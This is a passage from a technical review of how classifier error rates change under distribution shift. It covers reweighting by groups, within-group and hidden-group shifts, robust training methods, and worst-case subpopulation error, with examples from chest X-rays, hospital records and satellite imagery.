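| Total variation distance of 0.05 | 19.6% | 5% |
| Hellinger distance of 0.05 | 19.9% | 0.5% |
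| No kind of case more than 1.3 times as common | 19.0% | 0% |

The three assumptions raise the error bound by about the same amount for this network but by very different amounts for a very accurate one. A developer could therefore make an accurate classifier look safer by choosing a different measure of distance, so the choice needs a reason based on what might change at the hospital.

Kang and colleagues say that this certificate, unlike the one for fixed groups, is not tight, because the limit from Weber and colleagues is not guaranteed to be tight. For error rates, however, that limit is exact within a single group. A population reaches it if misclassified cases become more common and all others become rarer in proportion. The group shares and the group errors now vary together, so the problem is no longer convex. Kang and colleagues divide the possible shares into a grid, solve a convex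 problem with pessimistic shares in each cell, and take the largest result. This step also loses precision. A finer grid loses less but needs more computation.

They tested this certificate as before, but mixed different data into each group of the generated populations. The certificate stayed above the observed errors, by a wider margin than in the tests with fixed groups. The size of the shift, ρ, is again an input. They compute the certificate for a range of values, and a user has to decide which is realistic.

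### Training for shifts between and inside groups

Two methods from 2025 train classifiers to withstand both kinds of change. They measure changes inside a group with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far cases move as well as how many change. If every film becomes slightly darker and no new film is identical to an old one, the Wasserstein distance can still be small, while the total variation distance would be 1.

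*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) allows any mix of groups and lets each case move a limited distance within its group. It measures distance between the network's internal representations of two images, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how much the images' content differs. During training, the algorithm shifts each representation in the direction that makes the network's prediction worse, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and then adjusts the network. Cases keep their labels when they move. Each group combines a label with another attribute, so a change in a label's frequency counts as a change in the mix.

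To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in three image collections. One contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. They kept only blond men without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Ordinary group-robust training, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.8%, down from 89.3% on the original split. The two-level method reached 72.1%, down from 90.4%. In the bird images, the smallest group contained only waterfowl for training and only seabirds for testing, and the two-level method raised worst-group accuracy only from 91.7% to 93.7%.

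Each group's allowed distance is ε/√n_g, where n_g is its number of training cases, so the distance shrinks as the group grows. That makes sense for uncertainty due to a small sample, but having more films from an old scanner doesn't make them any more similar to films from a new one. To choose ε, the researchers arrange each group's cases along a line by similarity, hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and pick the value that gives the smallest group the highest accuracy. The allowed distance therefore reflects how varied the training data already are.

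In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) in practice use a penalty γ for moving cases instead of setting a distance, and try a range of values. On US census data, they trained a classifier to predict income with all education levels equally common, then tested it on people with the actual mix of education levels. Their method raised the average worst-group accuracy over ten runs from 56% to 61%, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 points. The results hardly depended on γ, which makes the method easier to use. But they concede that γ has no physical meaning, so a hospital couldn't use it to state how much its patients may change.

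Neither method provides an upper limit on the error in deployment. Both search for harmful changes using gradient steps, which can miss the worst one, so even the loss they compute during training is not a guaranteed upper limit. If a developer tests the finished classifier on fresh data from each group, the error rates in deployment can still differ from the test results by an unknown amount.

### Dividing groups more finely

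Counting portable and fixed machines separately would solve the problem in the earlier example. If the error stays at 12% and 24% for the two types of machine, the rise from 16% to 19.2% in the older band comes only from a change in their proportions. Reweighting over the finer groups then gives the correct error of 17.2%, without any allowance for this change.

Dividing a group into smaller cells increases the sampling error. If the developer divides the 12,229 older patients' images into ten equal cells, the Hoeffding margin grows from 1.3 points for the whole group to 4.1 points for each cell, even before any correction for the larger number of limits. The division tightens the bound only if it lets the developer reduce the allowance for within-group shift by more than the sampling error grows.

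A few groups are often enough for a single continuous attribute. In 1968 William Cochran calculated how much dividing two populations into strata reduces the bias between them. If the attribute is normally distributed, the outcome changes linearly with it and the strata are equally large, two strata remove about 64% of the bias, three remove 79% and five remove 90%. So if a shift towards higher ages would raise a group's error by 4 points, dividing the group into five age bands would leave about 0.4 points.

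Cochran's result covers only bias from the attribute that defines the strata. It doesn't help if the labels change among patients of the same age, or if the patients differ in something the hospital never recorded. It also assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with that attribute. If the error jumps at age 85, there needs to be a boundary at that age, and five equal bands might not have one. Three attributes with five levels each would create 125 cells, with an average of 98 of the older patients' images in each.

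A developer can avoid this growth by training a model to score each case by the chance, given its recorded attributes, that it comes from the deployment data rather than the source data. Among cases with the same score, the recorded attributes have the same distribution in both sets, so a few bands of the score can replace many cells. The forecast is still wrong if the classifier's error changes among cases with the same attributes.

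A finer division can even make the forecast worse. Suppose portable films are harder because hospitals use portable machines for the sickest patients. If a hospital replaces its portable machines with fixed ones and examines the same patients, the older band's error may well stay at 16%. A forecast by machine type would be 12%, the band's previous error on fixed films. Machine type is a useful group only if the difficulty of each type's films stays the same, which depends on how the hospital assigns patients to machines.

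### Groups that include the label

If each age band is divided into patients with and without an enlarged heart, a change in the disease rate becomes a change in the proportions of these smaller groups. In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) assume that the remaining inputs keep the same distribution within each combination of group and label. They argue that this suits medicine better than assuming covariate shift or label shift in the whole population. A disease doesn't cause a patient's age, and symptoms don't cause the disease, but patients of similar age and disease status may have much the same symptoms.

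The hospital can't count these finer groups without labels, so it has to infer their shares from the inputs. Cheng and colleagues compare the unlabelled deployment inputs with what each possible set of shares would produce. Their model lets the frequency of each combination change by the factor

exp(α_y + β_y x₁),

where x₁ is the group attribute, y is the label, and α_y and β_y are numbers estimated from the data. With two age bands and two labels, there are four such numbers for four combinations, so the formula imposes no restriction of its own. If x₁ is exact age, it does impose one, because the logarithm of the factor must change linearly with age.

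Cheng and colleagues prove that the data determine these numbers under two main conditions. First, no input in the source data can determine the label with certainty. Second, the other inputs must carry information about the label at enough different values of x₁. In the X-ray example, the second condition means the films must help distinguish enlarged from normal hearts in both age bands.

A simpler version applies the correction for biased group counts to the share of films that the network flags, which is 19% at the referral centre. With a sensitivity of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, the correction gives a disease rate of (0.19 − 0.08) / (0.45 − 0.08), or about 30%, and an error of 22% in this band. Both figures are correct because the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

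Suppose instead that the disease rate is still 17%, but the enlarged hearts are harder to recognise and the sensitivity falls from 45% to 25%. The network then flags only 11% of the films. From this, the correction computes a disease rate of 8% and lowers the error estimate for the older band from 16% to 12%, although the true error has risen to 19%.

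## How often do group-wise error rates hold up in practice?

There is no reliable figure for how often a classifier's group-wise error rates stay the same in deployment. To get one, researchers would need a random sample of deployments, with correct labels and the same groups recorded in both the test data and the deployment data. They have mostly studied the hospitals, states and years for which they had data, and sometimes chose a case because they knew a model did badly there. Their results show how large the changes can be, and under what conditions a forecast made by reweighting the group error rates comes close to the error measured from labels.

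### The same groups over ten years

The most direct check on the central assumption comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then measured the unchanged models' accuracy every quarter from 2014 to 2023, separately for men and women and for Black and White patients.

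Overall accuracy fell in all three models, and accuracy within each sex changed over time. In 2013 the models were more accurate for women than for men, by 12.5 percentage points for deaths, 9.6 for readmissions and 9.0 for pneumonia, and all three gaps later widened. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. Reweighting the 2013 error rates by sex would therefore have predicted a small improvement in overall accuracy, about half a percentage point (0.039 × 12.5) for the model of deaths, but accuracy fell.

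Error rates can change even when the gap between racial groups stays about the same. The readmission model's overall accuracy declined while the gap between Black and White patients hardly changed. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both groups, but more for Black patients.

The size of these changes depends on the cut-offs. Davis and colleagues chose cut-offs that balanced sensitivity and specificity, so the model that predicted deaths flagged every patient with a predicted risk above 3.8%. It classified about 78% of the 2013 test cases correctly, although a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 99% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, so changes in its accuracy mostly reflect changes in the number of false alarms.

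One possible cause of the drift is that patients' records listed more illnesses over time. Kidney failure appeared in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and in 14.6% from 2014 to 2023. Over the same decade, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. A model that associates kidney failure with readmission would flag more patients even though fewer came back. This would fit the rise in the readmission model's sensitivity over time. Dividing the patients by diagnosis would account for the additional kidney patients, but not for a lower readmission rate among patients with the same diagnosis.

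### The same groups at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether fairness carries over from one hospital to another. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from other places. Networks with a higher overall AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere.

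The gaps between patient groups were less predictable. For 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient attribute, the researchers measured how much more often each network missed illness in one group than in another. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and the gaps elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. It was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in five, meaning that networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

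These correlations compare networks with each other, so they help a developer choose one, but they don't show whether that network's error rates will hold at a new hospital. The correlation could be perfect even if every network missed twice as many cases there.

Labels for an enlarged heart appear on 12.1% of the images in the Stanford collection, 2.5% of those in the US National Institutes of Health collection and 22.6% of those in the Hanoi collection. In the X-ray example, which also uses images from Stanford, the disease rates are about 9% in the younger age band and 17% in the older one. If those rates were the same everywhere, a change in the age mix could only produce an overall rate between 9% and 17%. The National Institutes of Health and Hanoi rates fall outside that range, so the rate must have changed within at least one age band, because either the patients or the labelling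 differed.

Such a change is large enough to matter. With its overall sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 94%, the network in the example would misclassify about 7% of images in the collection with the lowest disease rate and nearly 17% in the collection with the highest. A forecast based on age alone could only give an error rate between 9% and 16%.

Studies published in 2025 tested the same model on different groups. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on patients from community hospitals, then compared its performance on held-out patients from those hospitals with its performance on patients from academic hospitals.

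Among patients aged 65 or older, AUROC was 0.05 lower at the academic hospitals. Among younger patients, AUROC was 0.07 higher there, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, was 0.26 lower. A lower death rate among younger patients at the academic hospitals could explain part of this difference. Precision falls when fewer patients die, even if the model ranks them just as well, but AUROC within a group does not depend on the death rate.

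None of these figures measures the change in error. If the model's predicted risks all doubled at the new hospital, its AUROC would stay the same, but it would raise more false alarms at a fixed cut-off. The study's small standard deviations, between 0.003 and 0.02 for these results, describe only the variation between five training runs with different starting values, not the variation between samples of patients.

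Changes in routine practice had even larger effects in some groups. One of the hospitals changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and the other for blood clots. Subasri and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory diseases after either change. It fell by 0.26 among patients with nervous system diseases after the change in the heart failure test. The researchers detected no shift in the data when two hospitals replaced a test for heart damage with a more sensitive version.

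### Separating changes in inputs from changes in outcomes

A group's error rate may change because the mix of cases inside the group changes or because similar cases have different outcomes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a test that distinguishes between these causes. It requires labelled data from both the original and the new setting.

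Let r₀(x) be the model's error rate on source cases with recorded features x, and r₁(x) its error rate on deployment cases with the same features. Write E₀ for an average over source cases and E₁ for one over deployment cases. The change in error within a group A is then

E₁[r₁ − r₀ | A] + ( E₁[r₀ | A] − E₀[r₀ | A] ).

The term before the brackets is the outcome change, which arises when cases with the same features have different labels than before, as they would under a stricter definition of an enlarged heart. The difference in brackets is the input change, which arises when the group contains more of the cases that the model was already more likely to get wrong. The earlier example with more portable films was purely an input change.

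SHIFT searches for groups using a minimum group size and a tolerance, both set by the user. The tolerance is the smallest rise in error worth reporting. On one part of the data, the method fits models that predict r₀ and r₁ from the features. To look for an outcome change, it collects every case whose predicted rise in error exceeds the tolerance. To look for an input change, it tries a grid of possible rules for forming a group, because adding a case to the group also changes the averages in the brackets. It then tests the chosen group on data not used in the search, so a group that looked bad by chance will usually fail the test.

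In one simulation, the labels changed only within a group that made up 7.8% of the cases, and overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The SHIFT test detected the change in 56% of repetitions, while two standard tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a neural network that predicts who has public health insurance. They trained the network on people in Nebraska and compared 3,166 other Nebraskans with 12,000 people from Louisiana, using 2018 census survey data. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana, where 40.4% had public insurance, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska. SHIFT detected both outcome and input changes that exceeded its tolerance of 5 points. The group it found for outcome changes made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, and accuracy there fell by 19.4 points.

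Multiplying the group's share by its decline gives 9.8 points, which is most of the overall decline. This is the group's contribution to the remainder that reweighting leaves out. A developer in Nebraska could not have defined this group before deployment, because the search that found it used labels from Louisiana.

Their other case study uses a model trained at an academic hospital to predict which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The researchers tested it on 7,468 cases from that hospital and 6,515 from a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The safety-net hospital had a higher readmission rate (18.5%, compared with 12.4%), and the model's accuracy was 6.1 points lower there. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the safety-net cases. That group contributes 6.4 points, slightly more than the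 whole decline, so the other patients and the change of mix must together have improved accuracy a little.

SHIFT also looks for the features behind a change. For the readmission model, it identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the input and the outcome changes. When one feature explains both, the two places may define it differently, so the researchers checked how the hospitals' data had been prepared. They found that the number of emergency visits had been extracted in different ways, and after they corrected this, the test for input changes was no longer significant. The check was necessary because SHIFT identifies any feature that the data do not rule out as an explanation, and few features can be ruled out with small samples.

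The declines of 19.4 and 15.4 points are larger than is typical for recorded groups. SHIFT looks for groups with large declines, so groups that a developer defines in advance, such as age bands, will often show smaller ones. Singh and colleagues also picked Nebraska and Louisiana because an earlier study of many pairs of states had found a large decline mainly for that pair. The case therefore shows that declines this large can happen when a model moves between states, but not how often they do.

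A small average decline in accuracy can hide a much larger decline within a group. The researchers also tested a network that recognises toxic comments on online articles. Its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women than on other comments. SHIFT still found a group, containing at least 5% of the comments, in which an input change had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

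### Forecasts compared with labelled results

Several methods reweight labelled source data to predict a classifier's performance on other data, and some researchers have checked these predictions against labelled results. In *Mandoline* (2021), users define the groups they expect to change, and the method estimates from unlabelled data how much each group's share has changed. The method's bias depends on how well those groups capture the shift, although moderately inaccurate group assignments did little harm in the paper's tests.

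*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposed a method for hospitals that can share only summary statistics. The method weights each labelled source patient so that the weighted data match the other site's statistics, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure. It then computes the model's performance on the weighted patients.

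El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, tested this method on five large US health databases. They trained models to predict five outcomes, including fractures and seizures, in patients with depression. One set of models used only sex and five-year age bands, and another added 84 items of medical history. They could then compare each model's estimated performance on another database with its performance measured from the labels there. The age mixes differed widely, with people aged 65 or over making up 0.7% of the patients in one database and 97.2% in another.

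The forecasts of the Brier score were very accurate for both sets of models. Those of AUROC were good for the larger models but only fair for the models based on age and sex. For some of the age-and-sex models, the forecast was further from the true AUROC than the unadjusted source value was. In some of these cases, the method gave no forecast for the larger model because its checks suggested that the source data contained too few patients like those in the other database, a problem that age and sex alone had not revealed.

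The success with the Brier score is less impressive than it looks, because the outcomes are rare. Fractures occurred in about 0.4% of patients in the database of employees and their families, and in 2.1% of patients in the database of retirees. A model that gave everybody the average risk would have a Brier score of about 0.004 for the employees and their families and 0.020 for the retirees, so most of the score depends on how common fractures are. The method also required somebody at the other site to know who had each outcome, because it used separate statistics for patients with and without it.

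*Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) later tested the method on multiple prediction tasks. It reports that 95% of the forecasts were within 0.03 of the true AUROC and within 0.0002 of the true Brier score. But for the scaled Brier score, which measures the improvement over giving everybody the average risk, 95% were within 0.07. An error of that size can be large relative to a model's score. The readmission model in the surgery study, for instance, had a scaled Brier score of only about 0.12 in 2013.

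### Faults in the data

A fault in data processing can make a forecast wrong even if neither the patients nor the classifier's performance has changed. Suppose 80% of a hospital's X-rays come from patients over 60, but its system loses half of all ages and replaces them with 50. The recorded share of older patients falls to 40%, so the forecast is 0.60 × 9% + 0.40 × 16% = 11.8%, while the true error is still 14.6%. The group recorded as younger now consists mostly of older patients, and its error has risen from 9% to almost 14%. If the classifier used the recorded age as an input, the fault could also change its predictions.

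Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied such faults with a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. When they increased the share of users who seldom listened, estimates of the score that assumed no change were off by 0.12 on average, and reweighting reduced this error to 0.01. They made the change by sampling more of the less active users, which almost guaranteed that the relationship between activity and cancellation would stay the same, as reweighting assumes. The result therefore shows that reweighting works when this assumption holds.

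They also simulated a failure to link two data tables, which set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The reweighted estimate then had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for an estimate that assumed no change. Users with no activity usually have a high risk of cancelling, but many of those with a false zero were still listening. Reweighting made the estimate worse because it treated them all as inactive.

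Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the fault in the labelled source data. If the deployment system now codes a feature differently, they recode it the same way in the source data and rerun the model. They then reweight the source cases to match the deployment mix, using only features the fault did not affect. The table shows results for faults of this kind, added to data that already differed between places or periods. Each figure is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The difference is the same for the error rate.

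| Prediction task | Assuming no change | Reweighting alone | Reweighting and reproducing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public data sets | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Cancelled subscriptions | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Loan defaults | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

For subscriptions and loans, reweighting alone was much better than assuming no change, even with a fault in the data. But an average miss of 3.9 points is more than half the gap between the two age bands in the X-ray example. The benefit also depends on the measure. When the subscription model received activity data one or two weeks out of date, reweighting reduced the average miss for accuracy from 12.6 to 5.0 points but increased it for the F1 score from 11.4 to 17.0.

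These tests favoured the full method because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and knew how to reproduce them. When they combined four faults and let the method identify only some, its estimates became less accurate with each fault it missed.

In a twelve-week simulation of the subscription model's use, the correct labels arrived after 37 days. The model's performance dropped sharply in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled was nearly double that of the week before. The estimate missed the drop even though it accounted for both the mix of users and the detected faults. The drop also appeared in the data without the added faults, and its cause is unknown. A company relying on the estimate would have used the model for another five weeks before it could detect the problem from the labels.

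## What can be bounded when the groups were not recorded?

A drop in performance like the subscription model's can happen when a kind of case that nobody recorded becomes more common. A hidden group is a set of cases that has its own error rate but can't be identified from any recorded attribute. For example, if a hospital's image records don't mention pacemakers, the X-rays that show one could form a hidden group.

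### How a hidden group changes the recorded ones

Suppose a share a_g of the source cases in recorded group g belongs to the hidden group. The classifier's error is h_g on these cases and r_g on the others, so the recorded group's error is

e_g = a_g h_g + (1 − a_g) r_g.

If the hidden group's share within g is b_g in deployment and nothing else changes, the recorded group's error changes by

(b_g − a_g)(h_g − r_g).

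This is a within-group shift, even though the hidden cases look just as they did before and so do the others.

In the X-ray example, suppose pacemakers appear on 10% of the younger band's films and 20% of the older band's. The network errs on 36% of the younger band's pacemaker films and 6% of its other films. In the older band, it errs on 40% and 10%. The overall error rates are then 9% and 16%, as before. If the share of pacemaker films doubles in both bands, these rates rise to 12% and 22%. A hospital where 80% of the images come from older patients then has an error of 20.0%, but reweighting the original band error rates still gives 14.6%.

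The hidden group's overall share can also change without a within-group shift. If a hospital starts treating more older patients, more of its patients will have pacemakers, even if the share with pacemakers in each age band stays the same. Reweighting by age fully accounts for this, so the forecast goes wrong only if the share changes within an age band.

### What the overall error still implies

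If a hidden group makes up a share a of the source data, its misclassified cases can't outnumber all the misclassified cases, which make up a share e. Its error is therefore at most

min(1, e/a).

With an overall error of 12.8%, a hidden group that makes up 20% of the source data has an error of at most 64%. One that makes up 5% could have an error of 100%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula for a classifier's error on the worst fraction of a data set. In its example, a classifier with 90% accuracy gets every case wrong in the worst tenth of the data.

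The formula requires a minimum size for the hidden group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) limits the loss in unknown groups by using the loss on the fraction of the training data where the model does worst, with that fraction set close to the smallest group's share of the data. Since nobody knows that share, the fraction becomes a setting to tune during training. A guarantee requires an argument, based on knowledge of the patients, that the hidden group is at least as large as the fraction used.

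Now suppose the hidden group's share rises from a to b, and cases inside and outside the group otherwise stay the same. Each hidden case then counts b/a times as much as before, and each other case counts (1 − b)/(1 − a) times as much, which is less than one. The deployment error is therefore highest when as many of the mistakes as possible lie in the hidden group. If the group is large enough to contain them all, so that a is at least e, then

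deployment error ≤ e × b/a.

If a is smaller than e, the classifier could get the whole hidden group wrong, and the remaining mistakes must lie outside it. In that case

deployment error ≤ b + (1 − b)(e − a)/(1 − a).

The table applies these formulas to an overall source error of 12.8%.

| Hidden share in source data | Hidden share in deployment | Highest error in hidden group | Highest overall error |
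|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 25.6% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 64% | 25.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 100% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% | 26.6% |

If the hidden group shrinks instead, the same formulas apply to the rest of the cases, whose share grows. For example, if the hidden group falls from 40% to 20% of cases, the others rise from 60% to 80%, and the error is at most 17.1%.

A hospital may be able to bound the growth b − a in a hidden group's share without knowing its source share a. In the worst case, the hidden group is exactly the set of misclassified cases, so a equals the source error and the overall error rises by the full b − a. For example, if the share grows by 15 points, an error of 12.8% rises to 27.8%.

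Recorded groups can tighten the bound. If the hospital knows that pacemaker films rise from 10% to 20% of the younger band and from 20% to 40% of the older one, each band's error can at most double, to 18% and 32% respectively. With 80% older patients, the overall error is at most 29.2%, compared with a true error of 20.0% in the example. The bound is this loose because it allows for a network that makes all its mistakes on pacemaker films.

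The formulas also magnify sampling error. With 22,281 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.8 percentage points to the source error at 95% confidence. When the hidden share doubles from 20% to 40%, that margin doubles to 1.6 points, which raises the bound from 25.6% to 27.2%.

The limit min(1, e/a) depends only on the overall error, so a classifier that always gives the same output for the same image can lower it only by making fewer mistakes. Zhai and colleagues avoid this restriction by picking one of several classifiers at random for each case. Suppose five classifiers each have 90% accuracy and no two misclassify the same case. Every case then has at most a 20% chance of a wrong result, so no group's expected error exceeds 20%. The average error is still 10%, and the same X-ray could get different results on two readings, which a hospital might not accept.

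### Groups that developers never reported

The same bound helps when a hospital records a group but the developer never published the classifier's error in it. Suppose a developer reports only that the overall error is 12.8% and that 54.9% of the test images came from patients over 60. The error for those patients is at most 23.3%. For a hospital where 80% of the images come from patients over 60, the overall error is at most about 18.7%. If the error in each age group were known, the same calculation would give 14.6%.

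Many medical device developers don't publish even this much. Bissoto and colleagues cite a scoping review of the public summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of these summaries reported race or ethnicity, 0.9% gave socioeconomic data, and fewer than one in five gave the ages of the people studied.

Reporting on race has since improved, but most summaries still omit it. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 included race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Without those figures or an overall error rate, a hospital can't calculate the bound either.

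*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that public summaries gave no demographic characteristics for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. It notes that manufacturers may have given the FDA information that the summaries leave out. The figures therefore describe what a hospital can look up, and may understate how many groups manufacturers tested.

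Better reporting would not reveal every hidden group. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that subgroup analyses in regulatory submissions generally require knowing in advance which groups matter.

### The worst subpopulation that chosen attributes can describe

The bound from the overall error is loose because it allows a hidden group to consist entirely of misclassified cases. Real groups share another trait, such as an age range or a type of machine, and a classifier usually gets some of their cases right. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) therefore considers only groups that a chosen set of attributes can describe.

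Let Z be these attributes, for example age, sex and machine type, and let μ(Z) be the classifier's average error among cases with the same attributes. A subpopulation of size α is a fraction α of all cases, selected by their attributes alone. The worst-case error W_α is the highest average error in any subpopulation of size α or larger. Sorting the cases by μ(Z) and averaging μ(Z) over the highest fraction α gives W_α. The attributes can be continuous, so nobody has to choose age bands in advance, and the worst subpopulation can combine several attributes.

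In the earlier example, a classifier errs on 5%, 10% and 30% of cases in three groups that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the source data. The worst fifth of the cases consists of all of the third group and one-third of the second, and its error is 20%. If only the overall error of 9% were known, the error in a group of this size could be as high as 45%.

W_α is also an upper bound on the error in deployment if no combination of attributes becomes more than 1/α times as common (five times for α = 0.2) and the error for each combination stays the same.

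A developer who doesn't want to commit to one subpopulation size can set the highest acceptable error instead. Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest size at which the worst-case error is acceptable. If the limit is 15% in the example, α* is 40%, because the second and third groups together have an error of exactly 15%. Every subpopulation with at least 40% of the cases then has an acceptable error, but some smaller ones do not. A low α* means the error is acceptable even for small subpopulations.

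### Estimating the worst-case error

The difficulty is that μ(Z) is never observed. A test shows whether the classifier got one 73-year-old woman's X-ray right, but not how often it errs on such patients. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model, μ̂, to predict the classifier's error from the attributes. They fit it on one part of the labelled data and use it to find the worst cases in another part. If ℓ_i is 1 when the classifier gets case i wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

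min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(μ̂(Z_i) − η, 0) ] + average of τ̂(Z_i)(ℓ_i − μ̂(Z_i)).

The expression with η is the average predicted error in the worst fraction α, and the minimum occurs when η is the cut-off between this fraction and the other cases. The weight τ̂ is 1/α for cases whose predicted error is above an estimated cut-off and 0 for the others. The last term therefore corrects the prediction by the difference between actual and predicted error among the cases above the estimated cut-off.

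For example, suppose the second model selects 2,000 of 10,000 cases and predicts an error of 30%, but the classifier gets 26% of them wrong. The correction is −4 points, so the estimate is 26%. To use all the data, Li and colleagues divide the cases into several parts, use each part once as the test set, and average the results.

The correction fixes wrong predictions for the selected cases, but it can't find cases the second model failed to select. If the model picks the wrong fifth of the cases, their true error is lower than that of the worst fifth, so the estimate tends to be too low. The method's confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the second model becomes accurate fast enough as the data grow. Li and colleagues prove results for finite samples, but these include an unspecified constant, so a hospital can't calculate a limit directly from them as it can from Hoeffding's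 inequality.

In a simulation, the correct labels were reversed for about 5% of cases. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 cases, the method's estimates approached the true worst-case loss for subpopulations making up 30% of the population.

A related method suits hidden groups that become more common within recorded ones. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) keeps the mix of some attributes fixed and lets others change. For example, a developer could keep the age mix fixed and use machine type to find the worst fifth of cases at each age. Li and colleagues dispute the proof that the method's estimator corrects for errors in its second model.

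### Choosing a model for future satellite images

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether worst-case performance on old data can identify the model that will do best on new data. They compared four neural networks that sort satellite images into 62 types of land use. The comparison used 11,483 images taken up to 2013, and the networks were then tested on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fourth was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images.

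All four networks classified about 60% of the older images correctly. One of the ImageNet networks had the lowest average log loss. But in the worst subpopulations by place, year and cloud cover, the CLIP network had a much lower loss than the others, especially when those subpopulations were small.

The CLIP network was also the most accurate on the newer images, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all the networks did worst, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31% to 33%. The experiment supports using worst-case performance to choose between models, although it is only one comparison of four networks. It doesn't test whether the method gives an upper bound on error, because the researchers estimated worst-case log loss and did not check whether later losses stayed below those estimates.

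They also applied the method to 4,788 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ up to tenfold between patients. A simple linear model predicted the dose about as well as three other models, even in the worst subpopulations. But in the worst 5% of patients, the squared prediction error was up to six times the average.

### What the choice of attributes leaves out

The worst-case error depends heavily on which attributes go into Z. If Z contains only age band in the X-ray example, the worst-case error can't exceed 16%, even though the network errs on 40% of older patients' pacemaker films, because grouping by age averages those films with their other films. If Z contains the whole image and its label, Z is enough to identify every mistake, and the worst-case error is min(1, e/α) again.

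As with finer groups, adding attributes makes the guarantee broader but less favourable. In the satellite experiment, the worst-case loss rose considerably when the researchers included the true type of land use in Z. More attributes also make the second model harder to fit. Li and colleagues suggest using a network's numerical description of an image or text as part of Z. This could capture features that nobody recorded, but only if they show up in the image or text.

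In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-subset approach to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used 60,998 hospital stays and chose 91 attributes, including more than 80 illnesses. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall but 0.919 in the worst 5% of stays.

They then used a rule-learning algorithm to describe the patients in the worst 10%. It found 13 groups, nine of which combined several attributes, so checking one attribute at a time would have missed those nine. The lowest AUROC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. An exhaustive search through 34,716 combinations of at most two attributes flagged 748 groups, including all 13. The shorter list is easier for doctors to review, but it can't provide an upper bound because it leaves out many groups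 with poor results. AUROC values also can't be used in a bound on the error rate.

### Finding groups in the images themselves

If the records lack the important attributes, researchers can use an algorithm to look for groups in the images. Bissoto and colleagues did this for the X-ray network in the running example. They used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and added the network's predicted probability of an enlarged heart. A clustering algorithm then divided the 22,263 validation images into 15 groups of images with similar values. They assigned each of the 22,281 test images to one of these groups and measured the network's performance.

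The network's error ranged from 8% to 39% in the discovered groups, compared with 6% to 20% in the recorded ones. The recorded group with the highest error was patients with oedema, or fluid in the lungs. If all of a hospital's images resembled the worst discovered group, the network's error there would be almost twice its error in the worst recorded group.

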